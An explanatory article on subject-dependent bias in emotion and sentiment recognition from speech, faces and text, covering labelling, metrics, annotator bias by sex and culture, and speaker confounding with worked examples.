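# Subject-dependent bias in emotion and sentiment recognition from speech, faces and text

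## What affect recognition is and what subject-dependent bias means

Affect recognition is the automatic inference of a person's emotion, sentiment or a related state from their voice, face or words. It includes software that marks a telephone call as angry, a photographed face as surprised or a product review as negative, and systems for detecting humour, stress or signs of depression. Researchers usually call the task speech emotion recognition when the input is a voice, facial expression recognition when it is a face, and sentiment analysis or emotion classification when it is text. Multimodal systems combine two or three of these inputs.

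Such systems work better for some people than for others. A model may recognise anger reliably in one speaker and miss it in another who is just as angry, or make more errors for women than for men. Subject-dependent bias is systematic error that depends on who the subject is, meaning the person whose speech, face or writing the system analyses.

### From a recording to a prediction

Suppose the input is a three-second recording of somebody saying "fine, have it your way". The raw audio contains thousands of numbers per second, most of them irrelevant to emotion. The first step turns these numbers into features, which are measurements that might be relevant. For years engineers chose the features by hand. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) lists speech rate, fundamental frequency (which listeners perceive as pitch) and intensity as the standard ones. A statistical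 model then learned from labelled examples which combinations of values tend to accompany which emotion.

*Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition* (Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and Schuller, 2025) dates the break with this practice to about 2016, when neural networks began to learn their own features from raw audio. From about 2020 the field moved to self-supervised speech models such as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. Researchers train these models on large amounts of unlabelled audio, then adapt them to emotion recognition with a much smaller labelled set. The paper attributes part of the gains to the models' encoding of words as well as tone, so a system that takes only audio may still depend on what the speaker said.

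The history for faces is similar. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026) describes how deep networks that work directly from the image replaced hand-made descriptions of texture and edges. Some face systems predict action units, which are coded muscle movements such as raising the lip corners. These systems either leave naming an emotion to a later step or omit it. For text, a language model converts the sentence into a list of numbers, and a small final layer maps those numbers to an answer.

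Voice and words carry different information about emotion. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) trained one audio model and two text models on podcast speech and scored them with the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC). CCC is 1 when predictions and labels agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. For activation, the scale from calm to excited, the audio model scored 0.65 on podcasts and the text models about 0.32. For valence, the scale from negative to positive, the audio model scored slightly higher than the text models on podcasts. On MuSE, a collection of unscripted monologues, the text models scored higher for valence, at 0.62 and 0.64 compared with 0.42 for the audio model.

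This is why some systems combine inputs. *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025) tests a depression-screening system that does this in about the simplest way. One model scores severity from the voice, another scores it from the transcript, and the final prediction is a weighted sum of the two scores. Other systems merge the features earlier, which lets a model respond to combinations such as cheerful words in a flat voice.

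Depending on the task, the output may be a class (anger, joy, neutral), a yes or no (humorous or not), or a number. Multimodal sentiment analysis, which uses words, voice and face together to predict how positive or negative an utterance is, commonly uses a score from −3 to +3. Other systems rate the clip on several scales, usually valence, activation (also called arousal) and dominance.

### What the label records

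Training and testing both require a correct label for every clip. The label can come from the instructions given to an actor ("say this line angrily"), an observer's judgement, or the subject's own report. Actors are the most common subjects in speech-emotion research. *Unrequited Emotions* (Wong, Talat and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 88 speech-emotion papers and found that 41% used IEMOCAP, a set of acted conversations. Sixteen of the papers gave healthcare as a motivation, and eleven of those tested their models on almost entirely acted speech.

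Even with actors, the label usually comes from observers. For MSP-Podcast, a large collection of podcast speech, several annotators rate each clip on seven-point scales, and the average of their ratings becomes the label. Averages and majority votes hide much of the disagreement between annotators. In AffectNet, a large set of face images from the internet, annotators agreed on only 60.7% of the images that two of them had labelled, according to Georgiou and colleagues. A model trained on such data is scored on how well it matches what observers perceived, which may differ from what the subject felt. Wong and colleagues object that papers often present their task as finding the speaker's true emotion, when the labels support only a claim about how third parties perceive the speaker.

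In MuSE, speakers rated themselves right after each monologue. El-Tawil and colleagues compared these ratings with observers' labels and found a CCC of −0.04 for activation, which means no agreement, and 0.30 for valence. The figures for IEMOCAP were 0.56 and 0.78, but there the actors rated themselves after watching their own recordings, which made them more like observers. The discrepancy carries over to models. On MuSE, the audio model's CCC for activation was 0.48 against observers' labels and 0.03 against the speakers' own. Valence results were much better on the passages with the highest estimated personal significance, where a language model reached 0.8, but that figure deserves some caution because the same model had produced the significance estimates.

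Writing poses the same problem. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 social media users labelled the emotions in 729 of their own posts, and strangers and five large language models then labelled the same posts. Averaged over emotions, strangers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race identified 29% of the emotions the writers had reported, and other strangers identified 24%. The language models identified 50%, and their guesses were correct about as often as the strangers'. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), which staged customer-service conversations, participants sometimes reported annoyance where annotators saw a neutral message. A customer-service system trained on those annotations would learn to miss some of the customers' annoyance.

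### Accuracy, recall, F1 and UAR

Studies of systems that output classes often report four scores. Accuracy is the share of all clips for which the predicted class matches the label. Recall, for one class such as anger, is the share of clips labelled angry that the model classifies as angry. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of the model's "angry" predictions that are correct. Unweighted average recall (UAR) is the mean of the recalls of all classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

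UAR is used because a model can have high accuracy just by always predicting the most common class. If 90 clips out of 100 are neutral and 10 are angry, a model that always answers "neutral" has an accuracy of 90% but a UAR of 50%, since its recall is 100% for neutral and zero for anger. Real collections are also skewed toward neutral, and UAR has been the standard measure in speech emotion recognition since the field's first public challenge in 2009.

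All four scores usually pool the clips of everyone in the test set, so they don't identify whose clips the model got wrong. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues therefore also compute the score separately for each speaker. They call the result the speaker's utility, because it is the benefit that person can expect from the system.

### Differences between individuals and differences between groups

Subject-dependent bias takes two forms, the first of which concerns individuals. Someone who always talks loudly may be marked as angry on an ordinary day, and someone who hardly moves their face may be marked as neutral on a very bad one, whatever their sex, age or origin. *Debiased Multimodal Understanding for Human Language Sequences* (2024) uses the phrase "subject-related prediction bias" for the errors a model makes when it ties its predictions to such personal habits.

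The second form concerns demographic groups. For example, *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025) reports considerably lower scores for female than for male speakers on both its test sets, and suggests that having more men than women in the training data contributed. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, use the narrower term "social bias" for systematic and unfair discrimination based on socially salient characteristics such as race, gender, accent or ability.

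A difference in a model's predictions for different groups is not enough to establish bias, because the groups may really differ. *Deconstructing demographic bias in speech-based machine learning models for digital health* (Yang, El-Attar and Chaspari, 2024) found significant differences between demographic groups in the anxiety and depression labels themselves, which its models preserved only in part. A model that predicted the same average anxiety for every group would look even-handed but be wrong. Bias should therefore be judged by the error, the distance between prediction and label. If annotators judge some groups differently from others, however, the labels are wrong too, and comparing predictions with them won't reveal the problem. Group bias can also be hard to distinguish from bias tied to individual speakers. The 30 speakers in the paper's anxiety data included only two Hispanic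 women, too few to separate a group difference from differences between individuals.

Whether a model works on people who were absent from its training data is a separate question, and many published tests cannot answer it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that when the same actors appear in training and test data, a model can score well by recognising the speaker instead of the emotion. An invented example, with figures given as accuracies, shows that a model can succeed on new people while treating groups unequally, or treat groups equally while failing on new people.

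| | Women in the training data | Men in the training data | New women | New men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 90% | 55% | 55% |
| Model B | 70% | 90% | 70% | 90% |

Model A fails on new speakers but is equally accurate for women and men. Model B is as accurate on new speakers as on familiar ones, but is less accurate for women in both cases. With equal numbers of women and men, A would score 90% and B 80% on familiar speakers, so a test on those speakers alone would rank A higher. A test on new speakers would correctly rank B higher, at 80%, but if it reported only the overall figure, it would hide B's gap of 20 percentage points between women and men.

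Model A's equal averages could also hide differences between individuals. Its 55% for new women might be the average of 80% for one woman and 30% for another, and its 55% for new men might break down the same way. The gap between groups would then be zero, but the system would be nearly useless to two of the four people.

### Where people meet these systems

Affect recognition probably influences pay most directly in call centres. For *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) surveyed more than 700 workers at British call centres in November 2025. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of agents were under constant voice recording, which typically includes sentiment analysis. Union representatives told them that scores related to sentiment can change the variable part of pay by up to 40%. Some workers reported unexplained drops in their scores, and many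 representatives suspected that the software penalises certain accents and neurodivergent staff. Workers cannot test that suspicion because they cannot see the scoring criteria.

Such software analyses every call, whereas a supervisor listens to a sample, and this is the usual argument for using it. Analysing more calls reduces random error but not systematic error. If the model scores an agent's ordinary voice as irritated, it will do so on the thousandth call as well as the first. In some call centres a manager can review a badly scored call, and Pannini and Benassi found less hostility to the software in workplaces where workers could challenge its scores.

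In mental-health screening, the output is an estimate of a person's condition. The system that Karlin and colleagues tested predicts scores on the PHQ-8, a 24-point depression questionnaire, from telephone calls between health plan members and their case managers. On 671 calls held back for testing, its average error was about four points, and the questionnaire's severity grades are five points apart. Across age brackets, sexes and levels of social vulnerability, the CCC ranged from 0.44 to 0.61 in the development and test data. The team, which includes staff of the company that makes the model, considers this performance stable.

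A system that screens for depression can miss patients who are depressed or wrongly flag patients who are well. *Validation of Machine Learning-Based Assessment of Major Depressive Disorder* evaluated a voice-based system with a recall of 70% for depressed patients and 62% for the rest. If 30 of 100 formerly depressed patients had relapsed, the system would miss nine of them, who might then go without treatment. It would also wrongly flag some of the 70 who are well, exposing them to needless follow-up. The paper gives 21 such false alarms, but a recall of 62% implies about 27. By the paper's count, a five-minute questionnaire would miss ten patients and wrongly flag 14.

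The choice of label also matters. *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument* applied one model to one set of recordings of pregnant women and checked it against two questionnaires. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.645 against the first and 0.510 against the second. One likely reason is that the second questionnaire covers bodily symptoms, which pregnancy can cause.

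A third setting is the car, where cabin cameras monitor drivers for stress, drowsiness or distraction. Georgiou and colleagues describe one system, EmoTake, that uses facial expression, head pose and body movement to predict how ready a driver is to take back control. If a system misses signs of drowsiness, the driver gets no warning, while a driver whose resting face is wrongly classified as tired may hear false alarms on every trip.

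## How people differ in showing emotion and in reading it

Much of the unevenness in affect recognition arises before anyone trains a model. People show the same emotion in different ways, and the annotators who supply the labels don't judge everyone's expressions alike. For example, a passenger can misread a driver whose resting face looks tired as easily as a camera system can.

### Display rules and dialects of expression

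Display rules are customs about which emotions to show, hide or exaggerate, and in whose company. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 studies of how people from different cultures move their faces. In one, Japanese and American students watched stressful films. Both groups made a similar range of expressions, but when a high-status experimenter was in the room, the Japanese students masked their feelings with smiles while the Americans' expressions stayed the same. A model that treats every smile as positive would label those Japanese students as pleased.

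Children seem to pick up such habits early. Among three-year-old girls, European Americans smiled more than Chinese girls in China or Chinese American girls, and Chinese girls adopted in the United States showed more disgust than girls growing up in China. But 84 athletes at the 2004 Olympics reacted to victory and defeat with similar expressions wherever they came from. Gallant and colleagues conclude that people produce largely the same expressions across cultures, with cultural nuances. They also criticize many studies for using nationality as a stand-in for culture.

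A related proposal is that cultures have "dialects" of expression. On this view, people in two cultures may express the same emotion slightly differently even when no custom requires them to hide it, much as people in two regions pronounce the same word differently. For example, students from Quebec and Gabon used partly different facial movements when posing some emotions.

If emotional expression varies between cultures as dialects do, people should read expressions from their own culture most easily. In *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition*, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies), Elfenbein and Ambady (2002) found that people recognised emotions from other cultures better than chance, but were more accurate with people from their own national, ethnic or regional group. This in-group advantage was smaller between groups with more exposure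 to one another. According to the psychology magazine In-Mind, the discovery was accidental because many of the 87 articles in the analysis set out to demonstrate universality and included a cross-cultural comparison unintentionally.

The same advantage appears in the voice. *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression* (2021) pooled 37 studies, with speakers from 26 cultural groups and listeners from 44. The further apart the speaker's and listener's cultures were, the less accurate the listeners were and the larger the in-group advantage was, a result the meta-analysis relates to the dialect theory. Li and colleagues found that, in writing too, strangers from the writer's own demographic group did slightly better than other strangers.

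Prejudice could also produce an in-group advantage, if people made less effort with foreign faces. Elfenbein, Mandal and colleagues tested this in *Hemifacial differences in the in-group advantage in emotion recognition* (2004), using composite faces built from only the left or only the right halves of photographs. Participants from the United States, India and Japan judged faces from all three countries, and the in-group advantage was greater for the left-half composites. Prejudice should affect both composites of a foreign face about equally, so the difference suggests that something in the expression itself matters.

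Elfenbein and Ambady found that members of majority groups were worse at judging the emotions of minority group members than minority group members were at judging theirs. If most of a dataset's annotators come from the majority, the labels will probably be least accurate for the minority, and collecting more clips of minority speakers won't correct those labels.

### How closely the face follows the feeling

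Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, examine the common belief that a person's emotion can be read from the face. By their criteria, a scowl is a reliable sign of anger if angry people usually scowl, and a specific one if people seldom scowl for other reasons. Both patterns should also hold across situations and populations.

The largest meta-analysis in the review covers 76 studies and 4,487 participants. Typically, experimenters showed people something meant to provoke an emotion, asked them how they felt and recorded their facial movements. The average correlation between the predicted expression and the measured emotion was 0.31, and the predicted expression appeared in only 22% of emotional episodes. This share ranged from 11% to 35% for individual emotions. Results outside the laboratory were similar. Of 55 judo fighters who had just won a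 match, eight smiled in the way psychologists associate with genuine happiness, and all eight were interacting with other people at the time.

Specificity is mostly unknown, because few studies report how often the expression appears without the emotion. Inferring anger from a scowl requires this number. Suppose people are angry 5% of the time, and scowl in 22% of angry moments and 5% of other moments. (Both 5% figures are invented.) Out of 10,000 moments, people would scowl in 110 angry moments and 475 others, so about 19% of scowls would occur in angry moments.

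Psychologists disagree about how to describe the association between emotions and facial expressions. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found an average effect of only 0.13 in studies that measured the full predicted expression, and concluded that no meaningful association exists. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) replies that their data show an association up to 1.5 times the size of the average effect in social psychology. Both descriptions can be fair, because a correlation of 0.31 is respectable for psychology but squaring it gives only about 0.1. Expression therefore accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in measured emotion, which makes it a weak basis for judging one person.

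No objective test establishes which emotion someone is feeling, so studies of facial expression rely on self-reports, observers' judgments or the experimenter's assumption that a particular film causes, say, fear. Errors in these measures could make facial expressions seem less informative than they are. Barrett and colleagues found no study that systematically measured spontaneous expressions during emotional events in small, remote societies.

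*Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen and Keltner, 2020) seems at first to contradict this review. Cowen and Keltner's team analysed 6 million videos from 144 countries to test whether people make similar faces in similar situations. Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game* describes the method. English-speaking raters in India gave 273,599 ratings of 186,744 short clips, and a neural network learned from these to recognise 16 expressions, such as awe, amusement and triumph. A second network assigned 3 million videos to 653 contexts, such as weddings and weightlifting. The team then measured which expressions went with which contexts in each of 12 world regions.

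The second network might have used the faces to identify the context, which would have made the result circular. The team therefore repeated the analysis on another 3 million videos, taking the context from titles and descriptions alone. The associations were slightly weaker but similar. Overall, 70% of the variation in how expressions went with contexts was common to all 12 regions. Cowen and Prasad (2021) explain in *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* that all 16 expressions had associations that held around the world, while up to 30% of the pattern varied by region. The 70% is therefore not the share of expressions that are universal.

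The main limitation is the raters, who all came from one country and chose among emotion words such as "anger" instead of describing movements such as a scowl. "Triumph" in the results therefore means a face that these raters would call triumphant. Cowen told Scientific American that the study doesn't infer what anybody felt.

That last point largely removes the conflict with Barrett and colleagues. If 10% of people at sporting events looked triumphant in every region, compared with 2% of people in other settings, the association would be the same around the world, but 90% of spectators would not look triumphant. A system that learned the association could describe crowds correctly on several continents and still be wrong about most of the individuals.

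### Individual voices and faces

People's voices obviously differ in pitch. A man might speak at 110 hertz when calm and 160 when excited, while a woman might speak at 200 when calm. A system that treats high pitch as a sign of excitement will rate her calm voice as more excited than his excited one. Comparing each speaker with their own normal voice would help, but three seconds of a stranger's speech isn't enough to establish what is normal for them. The system also can't simply remove the speaker's identity from the recording. Lin and colleagues point out that speech carries words, identity, accent and emotion in one continuous signal, so crude attempts to remove one often damage the others.

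People also differ in how much emotion they show. *From seeing to showing* recounts a classic study by the psychologist Landis, who provoked expressions with music, odours and electric shocks and found substantial differences between individuals. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios and found that, of 13 emotions, only fear, happiness and surprise came with moderately consistent facial movements.

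Some of the variation is anatomical. Facial muscles differ in size and arrangement, and according to Barrett and colleagues some people lack parts of them, so the same emotion may move two people's faces differently. Some people's faces resemble a scowl at rest, and observers tend to see them as angry and untrustworthy. Barrett and colleagues cite evidence that defendants who look untrustworthy receive harsher sentences.

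When people raise their cheeks in a smile, wrinkles form at the outer corners of their eyes, and both human coders and software can use these wrinkles as a cue. Ageing adds permanent lines, so an older person may have the same wrinkles when their face is at rest.

### Happy women and angry men in the labels

A face dataset may have more women than men labelled happy because the women in the photographs really smile more, or because annotators are quicker to call a smiling woman happy. The second cause is annotation bias. Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, separated the two by using action units as a standard of comparison.

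In the coding system that defines action units, happiness combines raised cheeks with raised lip corners. Anger combines a lowered brow, raised upper eyelids, tightened eyelids and tightened lips. Chen and Joo call the labels unbiased if women and men with the same action units are equally likely to receive the same label:

P(happy | action units, woman) = P(happy | action units, man)

This standard requires only that the same smile get the same label on a woman and on a man. It can be applied without assuming that a smile means happiness, an assumption Barrett and colleagues would dispute.

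Chen and Joo used the program OpenFace to code hundreds of thousands of faces, which were too many to code by hand. First they compared its output with experts' coding of 24,600 images. For raised cheeks and raised lip corners, it was equally accurate for both sexes. For lowered brows, it was right about 93% of the time for women and 85% for men, so they set a separate detection threshold for each sex, which brought both to about 86%. They did not check two of the four anger movements, tightened eyelids and tightened lips, because the experts had not coded them.

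Chen and Joo then examined two sets of laboratory photographs and three sets of web images. The table gives the share of faces labelled happy when both happiness movements were present, and the share labelled angry when the brow was lowered. KDEF is a laboratory set, and the others in the table come from the web. The AffectNet figures cover only its hand-labelled images.

| Dataset | Happy, men | Happy, women | Angry, men | Angry, women |
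|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDEF | 83.8% | 77.1% | 40.5% | 46.5% |
| ExpW | 80.1% | 87.0% | 14.5% | 12.6% |
| RAF-DB | 80.8% | 90.5% | 29.5% | 6.1% |
| AffectNet | 77.8% | 86.0% | 28.7% | 11.2% |

In all three web datasets, women were significantly more likely than men to be labelled happy when making the same two movements. Among people with lowered brows in RAF-DB, men were almost five times as likely as women to be labelled angry. In ExpW, the anger gap for lowered brows was not statistically significant, but men were slightly and significantly more likely to be labelled angry on most of the other comparisons. The differences in KDEF were not statistically significant.

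Chen and Joo suggest that the laboratory sets appear less biased because experts vetted the photographs, while people without special training labelled many of the web images. The laboratory sets' smaller size may also explain part of the difference. In the second laboratory set, the Chicago Face Database, among people with raised lip corners but no raised cheeks, women were labelled happy 10 percentage points more often than men. That gap is about as large as the corresponding gaps in ExpW and AffectNet, but it is based on too few photographs to be statistically significant.

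The evidence of bias in the labels is stronger for happiness than for anger. Women might smile more broadly than men, and recording only whether the lip corners are raised would miss that difference. But sex still predicted the happy label after Chen and Joo controlled for the intensity of both movements. For anger, they had too few images to hold all four movements constant, so they compared faces on one movement at a time. If men who lower their brows also tighten their lips more often than women who lower theirs, some of the anger gap reflects a real difference in expression.

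Chen and Joo found no significant sex bias for other emotions, partly because some were rare in the data, and no systematic racial bias in the happy labels. Age had a less consistent effect than sex. Among people in AffectNet with only their lip corners raised, 70.5% of those under 40 were labelled happy, compared with 58.4% of older people. In RAF-DB, however, among people with both their cheeks and lip corners raised, those aged 40 to 69 were labelled happy more often than those in their twenties and thirties. OpenFace may contribute to these differences, since Chen and Joo checked it for sex differences but not age differences. If it detects permanent wrinkles as raised cheeks, it will match some older people who are not smiling with younger people who are.

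### From biased labels to a biased model

To find out whether a model learns the annotators' bias, Chen and Joo trained one on ExpW and tested it on photographs from the Chicago Face Database. They balanced the test photographs so that 36.3% of each sex were happy, but the model classified 39.2% of the women and 33.4% of the men as happy. They then changed some of the training labels so that women and men with the same action units were labeled happy equally often, and retrained the model. The gap fell from 5.7 percentage points to 0.5.

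Changing labels means training on answers that may be false for the individual photograph, so Chen and Joo also developed a method that leaves the labels alone. During training, the program picks three images. The first two share the same action units and the third has different ones. If f is the list of numbers by which the model represents an image, the penalty for the three is

max(0, ‖f(first) − f(second)‖² − ‖f(first) − f(third)‖² + α)

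The two double-barred terms are squared distances. The penalty is zero once the distance from the first image to the third exceeds the distance from the first to the second by at least the margin α. A smiling man and a smiling woman therefore end up close together in the model's representation, even if annotators called only the woman happy. A separate weight sets how much this penalty counts relative to agreement with the labels.

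With this method, the average gap in happy classifications fell from 5.9 percentage points to 0.6. The best of four existing methods reduced it to 2.9, and one of the four increased it. On a smaller network with less training data, the new method reduced the gap from 7.9 points to 2.8. For anger, its advantage was negligible, with a gap of 1.8 points against 2.1 for the best alternative and a large spread between runs. The comparison reports only the gap between women and men. A model that guessed at random would have no gap, so the results don't show how much accuracy was lost through the correction.

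### Women and men as listeners

Annotators treat different subjects differently, and they also differ from one another. In *MES-P* (2018), a collection of emotional speech in Mandarin, seven listeners tried to identify the emotion that each speaker intended. The best listener was right 94% of the time and the worst 79%.

Chien and Lee (2023), in *Achieving Fair Speech Emotion Recognition via Perceptual Fairness*, focus on differences between female and male listeners. They argue that raters' biased perceptions enter the system as ground truth. Suppose women rate a clip 5 out of 7 for activation and men rate it 3. The same clip would average 4.6 with a panel of four women and one man, but 3.4 with one woman and four men.

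Chien and Lee use "perceptual fairness" to mean that a system should not build in the perspective of one sex. The first stage of their method removes the gendered viewpoint from the features through adversarial training, in which one network is trained to detect an unwanted influence and another to hide it. The second stage predicts how women and how men would perceive the clip, and lets the user choose between the two predictions. In a later version, *A Two-Stage Learning Strategy for Fair Speech Emotion Recognition* (2023), they report that the features and predictions were fair between the sexes on two measures.

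This kind of fairness concerns listeners and doesn't guarantee that the system works equally well for female and male speakers. A user who selects the female perspective also gets whatever biases female listeners share. *Detecting gender differences in perception of emotion in crowdsourced data* (2019) examined the gender of both listeners and speakers. The average difference between women's and men's ratings always went in the same direction, but neither group rated female and male speakers significantly differently. That collection, at least, showed no sign of the bias that Chen and Joo found in faces.

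Dividing listeners by sex also misses most individual variation. *Meta-PerSER* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) instead adapts the model to each listener using a few labelled examples.

### Why equal accuracy can hide unequal treatment

Developers usually test for bias by comparing a model's accuracy across groups. Cowen and Prasad, for instance, report that their expression model performed consistently across the demographic groups in an existing dataset with similar expression labels. This result is reassuring only if the labels are fair, because a model that has learned the annotators' stereotypes will score well on labels that reflect them.

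Comparing a model's accuracy for women and men can hide bias or falsely suggest it when the same expression is labelled differently by sex. In AffectNet, among faces with raised lip corners but no raised cheeks, 72.5% of women and 60.8% of men were labelled happy. A model that reproduced every label would be 100% accurate for both sexes, yet it would call women happy more often than men for the same smile. A model that called all these faces happy would treat both sexes the same, but its measured accuracy would be 72.5% for women and 60.8% for men. Judged by accuracy alone, the first model would appear unbiased and the second biased against men.

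## How a model comes to rely on who is speaking

Even with fair labels, a model can learn to predict sentiment from who is speaking. If most of one speaker's training clips are negative, that speaker's voice or glasses may predict the label as accurately as any sign of sentiment does.

In *Select-Additive Learning*, Wang, Meghawat and colleagues (2016) tested whether sentiment depends on the speaker in MOSI, a collection of 2,199 clips from 93 YouTube film reviews, each by a different person. Their chi-squared test compared each speaker's counts of positive and negative clips with the counts expected if sentiment were unrelated to the speaker. If it were unrelated, differences at least as large as those in MOSI would arise by chance with a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

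The dependence is unsurprising, because each person appears in only one video and somebody who hated a film will say one negative thing after another. The test therefore can't distinguish gloomy people from people who saw a film they disliked. The tiny probability also doesn't mean that the dependence is strong, since even a weak dependence produces a tiny probability when there are enough clips. Whatever the cause, though, the speaker's identity helps a model predict the label.

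Wang and colleagues illustrate the danger with an invented dataset in which everyone who wears glasses happens to express negative sentiment. A model trained on it learns to associate glasses with negative sentiment and will misclassify cheerful people who wear them.

Accidents like this are likely in small datasets. Wang and colleagues used 62 of the MOSI speakers for training and validation. Suppose half of the reviews are negative and five of the speakers wear glasses. The chance that all five of their reviews are negative is 1 in 32. But speakers have hundreds of visible and audible traits, and among 100 traits that each belong to five speakers, about three would by chance appear only in negative reviews. The 62 people supplied about 1,250 clips, but twenty clips of one person in glasses give a model hardly more information about glasses than one clip does.

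### Usual labels and personal styles

A model can come to rely on the speaker in two ways. It can learn each speaker's usual label, so that recognising the speaker is enough to guess the label well. It can also learn each speaker's style of showing emotion and wrongly apply it to other speakers.

A model can learn each speaker's usual labels only if speakers differ in their labels and the model can tell the speakers apart. The second condition seems easy to meet. Ning, Onal Ertugrul and Salah (2024), in *Representation Learning and Identity Adversarial Training for Facial Behavior Understanding*, examined a network whose task was to detect action units, or facial muscle movements, in BP4D, a set of videos of 41 people. They froze the network so that it could learn nothing more, then trained a single simple layer on top of it to identify the person in the image. The layer was right up to 83%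 of the time, compared with 2.4% for random guessing.

Voices give a similar result. *Privacy versus Emotion Preservation Trade-offs in Emotion-Preserving Speaker Anonymization* (2024) gave a small speaker-recognition network only the internal features of an emotion recogniser, and the network could still tell the test speakers apart. Emotion can also be recognised from x-vectors, which are compact descriptions of a voice produced by a network trained to recognise speakers. In *An empirical analysis of information encoded in disentangled neural speaker representations*, Peri, Li and colleagues (2020) found that a classifier using x-vectors chose the correct emotion out of four in 91.5% of a set of IEMOCAP clips. IEMOCAP has only ten actors, so part of that score may come from recognising an actor and guessing that actor's most common emotion.

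A model's features can reveal the speaker without the model using that information to predict emotion. Ning and colleagues have some evidence that their model did use it. When they trained the network to discard identity, its average F1 on people absent from the training data rose by 0.5 to 1.4 points across three datasets. The gain is small, but the training didn't remove identity completely. The added layer still identified the right person 27.9% of the time, and Ning and colleagues suspect that it was using the background.

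Diagnosis is the extreme case, because all of a patient's recordings usually carry the same label. A model that recognises a patient from the training data can therefore give the right label without detecting any symptom. In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) varied how many speakers appeared in both the training and test data of DAIC-WOZ, a collection used in depression research. Three models of differing complexity did significantly better when speakers overlapped, and their accuracy dropped sharply on new speakers. Yeh and colleagues kept the amount of training data constant, so a shortage of data can't explain the drop.

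*Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) calls this problem "identity confounding" and found it hard to avoid even in simulated data. It arose when people differed in the average or spread of their measurements, and also when people had similar measurements overall but each person's successive recordings resembled one another. It disappeared only when every recording was an independent draw from the same distribution, which is never true of real voices.

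Personal styles can mislead a model even when every speaker has the same mix of labels. According to *Beyond Accuracy*, the same actors record every emotion in RAVDESS, EMO-DB and SAVEE, three widely used sets of acted speech. If an actor recorded each emotion equally often, recognising the actor would help a model predict the emotion only if it had also learned how that actor sounds when angry and when sad.

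*Causal Intervention for Subject-Deconfounded Facial Action Unit Recognition* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem with smiles. One person raises her inner brows when she smiles. Another raises his whole brows and drops his jaw, and a third may have difficulty contracting the muscles that raise the cheeks. Since facial muscles tend to move in combination, models infer some action units partly from others. A model trained on these three people may expect raised brows with a smile and give too little weight to raised cheeks. It may then make errors on a fourth person who smiles in the ordinary way.

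*Debiased Multimodal Understanding for Human Language Sequences* gives examples from MOSI. Three speakers tend to use the words "but" and "just" when expressing negative sentiment, and two of them also grimace and purse their mouths. A model that had learned these cues misjudged a fourth speaker. The paper calls the examples strong evidence, but four speakers can't show how common the problem is. "But" may be a fair sign of criticism in English film reviews generally. Finding out whether it is a personal habit would require comparing its use across a large number of speakers.

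The MOSI paper advises against putting clips from the same video in both the training and test data. It notes that this may stop a model from scoring well by remembering a speaker's average mood. The model can still learn personal styles in training and apply them to speakers it hasn't seen.

### The effect of a confounder in numbers

Both *Debiased Multimodal Understanding* and Chen and colleagues treat the subject as a confounder, a variable that influences both the input and the label and so creates a misleading association between them. Let X be a cue such as pursed lips, Y the label "negative", and z a speaker. The association in the data is

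P(Y | X) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z | X)

This is an average over speakers of how often the cue accompanies the label. The weight P(z | X) is the speaker's share of the clips that contain the cue, so people who purse their lips a lot have the most influence on what pursed lips appear to mean. The adjusted version changes only the weights:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z)

Here P(z) is the speaker's share of all clips, with or without the cue. The notation do(X), from Judea Pearl's causal theory, means setting the cue from outside instead of observing where it occurs.

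Suppose speakers A and B each supply 500 clips. A purses the lips in 80% of clips and is then negative 90% of the time. B does so in 20% and is then negative 30% of the time. That makes 400 pursed clips from A, of which 360 are negative, and 100 from B, of which 30 are negative. Altogether, 390 of the 500 pursed clips are negative:

- Observed: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78
- Adjusted: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60

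Whether the adjustment solves the problem depends on what the speakers are like when their lips are relaxed. The table gives the share of negative clips for two invented versions of the example.

| | A | B | Observed | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual labels, lips pursed | 90% | 30% | 78% | 60% |
| Usual labels, lips relaxed | 90% | 30% | 42% | 60% |
| Personal styles, lips pursed | 90% | 30% | 78% | 60% |
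| Personal styles, lips relaxed | 20% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

In the version with usual labels, pursed lips are unrelated to either speaker's sentiment, but A is negative more often than B and also purses more often. Pursing therefore looks like a strong sign of negative sentiment in the observed data, where 78% of clips with pursing are negative, compared with 42% of clips without it. After adjustment, the share is 60% with or without pursing, so the false cue is gone.

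In the version with personal styles, A purses their lips when negative and B does so when positive. After adjustment, pursed lips remain a moderate sign of negative sentiment, which is correct for A but backwards for B. Reweighting cannot produce a single rule that is correct for both.

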